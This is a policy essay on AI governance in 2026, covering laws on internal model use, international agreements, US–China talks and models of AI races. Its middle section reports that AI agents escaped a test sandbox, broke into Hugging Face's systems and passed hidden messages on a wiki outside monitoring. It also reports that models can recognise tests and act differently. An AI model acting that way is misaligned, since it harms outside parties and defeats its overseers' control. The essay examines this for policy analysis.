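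During the six months of internal use, the San Francisco company sends about two summaries of its risk assessments to California's emergency office. The state can fine the company for breaking its own safety framework but cannot order it to switch the model off. In Shanghai, the company's own ethics committee may have to review the project, while in Moscow no review is required. The European Commission believes that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life, so a company planning a European release may also have to evaluate the model and protect it from theft during these months. But the Commission's power to restrict a model applies to the market, where this one has not yet been released.

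These months matter because developers usually have stronger models in-house than they offer to the public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that developers may run these models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do.

When the company releases the weights, it still needs no approval in San Francisco. It must publish a report on the model, and it can offer the federal government early access if the model's hacking abilities qualify. In Shanghai, officials must approve a public chatbot built on the model, but the company can publish the weights without that review. In Moscow, the company needs approval only if it wants an official status. For Europe, the company must already have evaluated the model and reduced the systemic risks, and the Commission can order the model withdrawn if the company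 has not done enough.

A withdrawal order would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. In its July 2026 *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates open-weight developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" and closed-model developers' ability as the highest available, "but currently insufficient". The last good chance to stop this model would therefore be before publication, but none of the four governments has an explicit power to stop it then.

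### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had an accident with models at this internal stage. It was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research prototype, which it said it had never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents running on the two models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to find solutions to the test.

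Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged the tests on June 27, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them.

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, three days before OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on July 20 and informed the public on July 21.

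It is less clear when governments found out. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. This conflicts with European Parliament member Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI connected its models to the attack only on July 20, so it could have given the Commission about a day's notice at most. In the United States, the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general later told OpenAI to preserve its records. Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to the company for answers.

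### Which law applied?

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under any American AI law. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The last condition is the hardest to meet here, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

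Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions without the information a report would contain. Even a compulsory report would have given them few details, since these laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

The case for a duty to report the incident is stronger under the EU's AI Act, and Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to do so. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not on the market, and OpenAI says the unreleased prototype was mainly responsible. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. It is harder for OpenAI to rely on the exemption because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. The Commission could not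 impose fines until August 2, three weeks after the attack.

The rules are even harder to apply to an incident that does no measurable damage. For two months, OpenAI agents passed messages to one another on an inactive German-language wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI's monitoring did. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nothing was missing from the wiki and nobody showed that it was harmed, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. Reporting duties also don't help when a developer fails to notice an incident.

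Other organisations have had similar accidents. The Chartered Governance Institute reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Even failures this rare will recur because developers run so many tests. In July 2026 agents also carried out an unsanctioned hacking campaign against real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

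### What the UN panel concluded

The UN panel of 40 independent experts examined the OpenAI incident in a brief released on September 21, 2026. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

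The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, disregard safety instructions they have understood and hide what they have done. If so, better-secured test environments may not be enough, because more capable agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel says stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control stronger agents.

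In its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel says it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a good reason to share reports across borders, even between rivals. The panel makes no recommendations but describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

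Independent scrutiny of this incident was limited. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR agreed to answer specific questions, not to fully investigate the causes. By contrast, public investigators can usually demand the evidence they need after a plane crash.

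### Is existing law enough?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's focus on misalignment. They argue that the system did what its builders had set it up to do, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and weak or unenforced rules against harmful shortcuts. They consider the incident corporate misconduct and argue that existing liability is reason enough to act, without relying on a contested theory about catastrophe.

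They are right that OpenAI is responsible for how it tested its models, especially after the June alert. But a company can be careless in containing a system that also pursues goals nobody intended. Both explanations point to a similar gap in the law, because almost no officials check a developer's test environments or its models' behaviour before release.

A stronger argument for relying on existing law is that legislating too early could lock in bad standards. For example, a law based on the European Parliament's 2017 description of smart robots would have missed ChatGPT. Liability adapts more easily, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Criminal law and sector rules also cover many harms, whether or not they involve AI.

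Liability works much less well for extreme harm, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention, when up to $10 billion would be justified. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

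In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel's brief raises this problem too, along with the difficulty of proving causation and of deciding what counts as reasonable care. Causation would be especially hard to prove if a stranger had altered an open-weight model before using it. Criminal law has a different weakness, since most hacking offences require intent and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Courts also cannot compensate people killed in a pandemic or restore control over an AI system that has permanently escaped.

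### Acting before the evidence is clear

Supporters of early rules therefore argue that governments cannot wait for proof of such dangers. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that clear evidence may come too late to be useful. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold in a year, and most legislatures need at least a year to pass a major law and bring it into force.

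Governments also depend on developers for much of the evidence they have. The panel finds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour, which makes the results less reliable. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

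None of this proves that a catastrophe is likely. Experts disagree sharply about the most extreme outcomes, and the panel says no reliable estimate of their probability exists. Banning every technology with an unknown chance of disaster would sacrifice many useful ones, but uncertainty is a poor reason to leave officials uninformed. The panel calls the evidence problem "serious but not insurmountable" and points to independent testing, incident databases and monitoring after release.

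Rules that produce evidence are easier to justify than detailed technical standards because they remain useful even if the worst fears turn out to be wrong. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those involving unreleased models, before anyone is harmed. An agency could change the list of reportable events as it learned more. Their proposal would also keep trade secrets confidential and let companies report less urgent matters periodically, which would reduce the cost.

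If a reporting duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose minimum requirements for the assessments as well.

Reports alone would not stop a dangerous project. To stop one, an authority would need the power to order a pause on evidence short of proof. It would sometimes be wrong, and it might use the power against a company it disliked. Short pauses that expire unless a court extends them would limit both problems, though even a short delay could hurt a company competing closely with foreign rivals.

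## What have governments agreed on so far?

As of December 2026, governments have signed many declarations about AI and set up several forums to discuss it. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become, or obliges a country to let others check what its developers are doing. Governments have also not agreed to a simultaneous pause by every leading country, under which no company would lose ground to foreign rivals. The most specific promise reported between the two leading powers is that a human should be involved in major military decisions, and the evidence for it is an American official's television interview.

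### Shared principles in 2019

In May 2019 the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopted the OECD AI Principles. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly throughout their lives and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even if people misuse them in foreseeable ways. In 2024 the OECD countries added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are a recommendation and not legally binding, and nobody has the job of deciding when a risk is unreasonable.

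China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, but both belong to the G20, a group of large economies. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed explicitly non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This meant that the United States, China, the European Union and Russia had all accepted much the same text. They agreed easily because the principles were so general that each government could claim to be following them already.

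### Eleven principles on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on AI concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers.

States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven guiding principles, which do not ban any weapon. The most important affirm that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for using them because nobody can hold a machine to account.

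The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States has preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons with several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started, and few armies would want such a weapon.

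Most other governments want to go further. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 164 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgent need to address these weapons. But the resolution is a recommendation, and the Assembly cannot force the CCW to act on it.

### What the 2026 review conference produced

On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a report by consensus. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* says the report defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that it left out weapons designed to strike people directly.

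The convention's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Partway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a treaty.

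*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included a decision to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

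The experts have until the end of 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only afterwards, again by consensus, whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The wording of earlier mandates gives the Swiss view some support. In December 2021, states asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The next mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself. However, states took five years to get from possible measures to the start of drafting, while armies were already using AI to help choose targets.

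Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the states that object. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines completely, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In a 2023 paper for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Simon Cleobury calls this a common dilemma in arms control. The consensus rule makes agreement hard to reach, but it also protects the major powers, so they tend to stay out of treaties made without it. Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. ThePrint notes that European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia.

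Voluntary declarations on military AI have also lacked support from some of the largest powers. The United States launched one on responsible use in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and the United States and China did not sign.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

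Since 2023 governments have also held a series of summits on AI in general, each of which ended with a non-binding declaration.

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia, which did not take part |
| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | China, which attended |
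| Paris, France, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Neither of the two leading powers refused |

At Bletchley Park the signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. This was the first time the United States and China had jointly recognised such a danger, though they did not promise any specific action. The signatories also backed the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

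The closest thing to a limit came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define in advance what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. If they all kept this promise, it would apply to training and internal use, which most national laws do not cover. But each company sets its own level and faces no penalty for changing it.

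The later summits attracted more signatures and focused less on catastrophic risks. The Paris statement dealt largely with access, jobs and the environment. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. Britain found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, while the Trump administration was worried about excessive regulation. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which made participation in its initiatives voluntary. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at that summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The American signature is therefore weak evidence that the administration had become more willing to accept limits.

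In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, adopted its own voluntary code for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In June 2026 its leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to their summit in Évian, France. They discussed sharing information about incidents, but the summit's final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

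### The Council of Europe's convention

One general AI agreement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, would be legally binding. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel signed it that September, on the day it opened for signature, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China has not signed, and Russia has been outside the Council since it was expelled in 2022.

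Countries that sign the convention must also ratify it to become parties. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it still lacked those ratifications and was not in force. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration seems unlikely to ratify.

Parties would have to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lives. They would have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The exceptions are wide:

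- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It generally does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights.
- For private companies, a party may choose "other appropriate measures" instead of the convention's own obligations.

A frontier developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house could fall under the last two exceptions. The convention is better suited to harms such as biased welfare decisions, where a public authority uses a finished system on identifiable people.

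### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN has the widest membership of any forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can make rules for states or companies.

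The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce a report every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each assessment.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining over the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its own procedures. Independence from industry was less controversial, but four of the 40 experts work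 mainly for large American technology companies. The panel can work quickly and say things that governments dislike, but governments can more easily disown its findings because they do not approve them line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

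Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. The difference is understandable, since most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about being left without the technology. A large majority at the UN might therefore not make limits on advanced AI its top priority.

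The dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated text. CADE lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI among countries, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. A co-chairs' summary records what participants said but does not commit them to anything.

Participants also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives so that countries could, for example, use the same terms and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but accepts that it cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Shared definitions would still help anyone who later tried to write a treaty.

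The second session will take place in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the panel's next annual report. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session.

### Two rival groupings

China and the United States are each building their own organisations. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Ten new partners joined it in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

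| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China, with headquarters planned in Shanghai | United States |
| Size in summer 2026 | 29 signatories | 24 signatories |
| Legal form | International agreement, which China ratified in November 2026 | Non-binding declaration |
| Main purpose | Cooperation on AI innovation and development | Secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths |
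| Announced limits on dangerous AI | None | None |

The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Members align their policies on supply chains and may receive American funding. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

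The Chinese-led body has a firmer legal basis because its founding agreement is a treaty. Such agreements usually oblige members to help run and fund the organisation, and Chinese officials describe this one as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. At the same Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance. The organisation might therefore take up safety rules later, but it is unlikely to attract the American companies that such rules would most need to cover.

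### The US–China talks of 2026

Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Talks between the two countries therefore matter more than any others. The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

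President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The American account dealt mainly with trade, but it also included shared positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). This is a good reason to be careful with any agreement that only one of the two governments describes. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) says the summit brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

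The first report of planned AI talks between the United States and China appeared on July 21, according to Asia Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. After the visit, both governments published what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

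| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | Agreed to establish a communication channel |

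The two versions match on every important point, so the dialogue and the channel are the best-documented results of the year. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use its new term for AI. But the Chinese text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both still used "artificial intelligence".

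Neither text commits either country to limit, test or inspect anything. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington could persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. But the published texts do not oblige Washington to call, and it could call only if the company had noticed the escape and told the government.

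The September visit also produced a promise on military communications. China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

On November 11, Sputnik reported that Bessent had said the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm despite new American restrictions on advanced chips. Around the same time, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin called for fewer nuclear weapons.

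The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the understanding to Bessent alone. His descriptions of it varied. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

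A rule that covers every military decision would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while one that covers only the launch of major operations would let a general approve an offensive and leave the targeting to machines. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024, because an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is involved but has little control over the decisions.

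Bessent gave the interview on the last scheduled day of the CCW conference in Geneva, where American diplomats were resisting a mandate for a binding treaty. The two positions are compatible, because a government can favour human involvement as a policy and still refuse to make it a legal duty. American policy is also changing. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Even a strict version of the Shenzhen understanding would restrict only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to develop more capable systems.

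Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably spend much of it on tariffs, because their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. They could also publish an agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding and decide which AI incidents to report to each other.

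## Why have states not agreed to limit dangerous AI development?

States have not agreed mainly because one that holds back alone may lose to one that does not, and neither the United States nor China has an accepted way to check whether the other is holding back. The two also disagree about how dangerous AI is and what a limit should cover. Commercial interests, disputes over chips and copied models, and other countries' fear of being kept permanently behind make agreement harder. Several of these obstacles are weaker than they first appear.

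### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The journal *AI and Society* published the model in 2016, and work on AI races still builds on it.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team with a safety level of 0.7 wins, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

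The last factor is "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. The model's predictions are for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, every team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves safety. If everyone's skill is public, the best team wins with a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by enmity, again up to 1, so the danger is greatest when the top two teams are closely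 matched.

With a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

Halving enmity in the model's two-team case cuts the risk from 67% to 42% if skills are public, and from 50% to zero if they are unknown. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

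More competitors usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is more surprising, because it suggests that rivals should know less about each other. In a race without an agreement, a leader who cannot see a rival close behind has less reason to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because either rival might secretly be ahead. The two findings are compatible, since secrecy could make an uncontrolled race somewhat safer and also harder to end.

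An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the race, which gives some grounds for hope. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, but few of them had any prospect of leading the field.

### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows why even two states might fail to agree. Each can race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 10, sharing the benefits is worth 5 and losing is worth 0. If either state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −40 to each and leaves no prize. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

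If one state holds back, the other can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* from racing and 5 from holding back too. Racing therefore has the higher expected value for that state if the risk, *p*, is below 10%. The table shows what a state can expect if it estimates the risk at 2% or 20%.

| | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 9 | 0 |
| Both race | 4.1 | −4 |
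| It holds back alone | −0.8 | −8 |

At 2%, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both race, each gets 4.1 instead of the 5 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At 20%, mutual restraint is stable because a state that broke it would fall from 5 to 0. Mutual racing is also stable, since a state that stopped alone would fall from −4 to −8. Both governments want to hold back, but each will do so only if it is confident that the other will.

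*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of coming second makes states race however large the catastrophe would be. In its model, a state that expects its rival to race faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the risk doesn't affect its decision. But this conclusion depends on what each side expects of the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms choosing their speed over time, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes at intermediate levels of danger. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain.

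If one government believes the risk is 2% and the other believes it is 20%, the first will race whatever the second does. The second can predict this, so it races as well, because it expects −4 from racing and −8 from holding back. A promise from the first government would not help, because that government expects 9 from breaking the promise and only 5 from keeping it.

The two governments could still reach an agreement in three ways. Shared evidence might raise the first government's estimate of the risk above 10%, and it would then want to keep its promise. Reliable detection, with a penalty of more than 4 for cheating, would have the same effect even if neither government changed its estimate. The worried government could also reward the other for holding back. It estimates that it gains 9 when both stop racing, so it could offer slightly more than 4 and still benefit, but only if it could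 check that the other had stopped.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumptions behind racing, arguing that states may overestimate what the winner would gain and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Much depends on whether the first country to build a far more capable system would gain a large and lasting advantage, which nobody can yet determine. Leaders may also take risks that a calm calculation would not support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study with human participants, links unsafe choices to falling behind. Volunteers in a game are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the finding suggests that the country in second place may be harder to reassure than the leader.

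### When inspections reveal too much

Most solutions to the game require each side to see what the other is doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this requirement is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain arms races, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. However, inspections may also reveal information the state needs to keep secret.

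In one model of arms control, an agreement has to meet two conditions. First, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying. The required likelihood is higher if a state could build the forbidden weapon quickly or gain a lot of power from it. Second, inspections must not reveal so much about a state that its rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

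Suppose inspectors need at least an 80% chance of catching a violation to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 60% chance would also show them how to destroy the inspected country's defences. Then no level of inspection would be acceptable to both sides, even if both want to stop arming.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would exploit them to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections. The great powers had more success in limiting large warships, which they could monitor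 by spying.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on warships. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, and they give cyber weapons as an example. The same data centre can be used to run a chatbot or to train a hacking system. To tell which it is doing, an inspector might need to see the developer's code, training data or model weights, which a rival would want to steal.

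The same theory also offers the best reason for optimism. It implies that if inspections had no effect on the military balance, the two sides could always find an acceptable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections are safer at sites that belong to civilian companies and contain few military secrets. Many AI data centres fit that description better than missile bases do, although this becomes less true as developers take on military work. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on whether technical monitoring can confirm compliance without exposing the model.

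Better monitoring would not be enough if governments did not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

### What would an agreement limit?

States would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous development. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses, but the same general-purpose AI model often serves both. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. A better coding agent can help a bank, but also a laboratory that wants to use AI to build the next AI model.

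The compute thresholds in EU and Californian law mainly trigger duties to assess and report risks, so they do not settle which AI projects an agreement should stop. Governments would argue much harder over a threshold for stopping projects, and each would prefer a definition that spared its own plans. Such talks could resemble those on autonomous weapons, where China supports a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few that any army wants.

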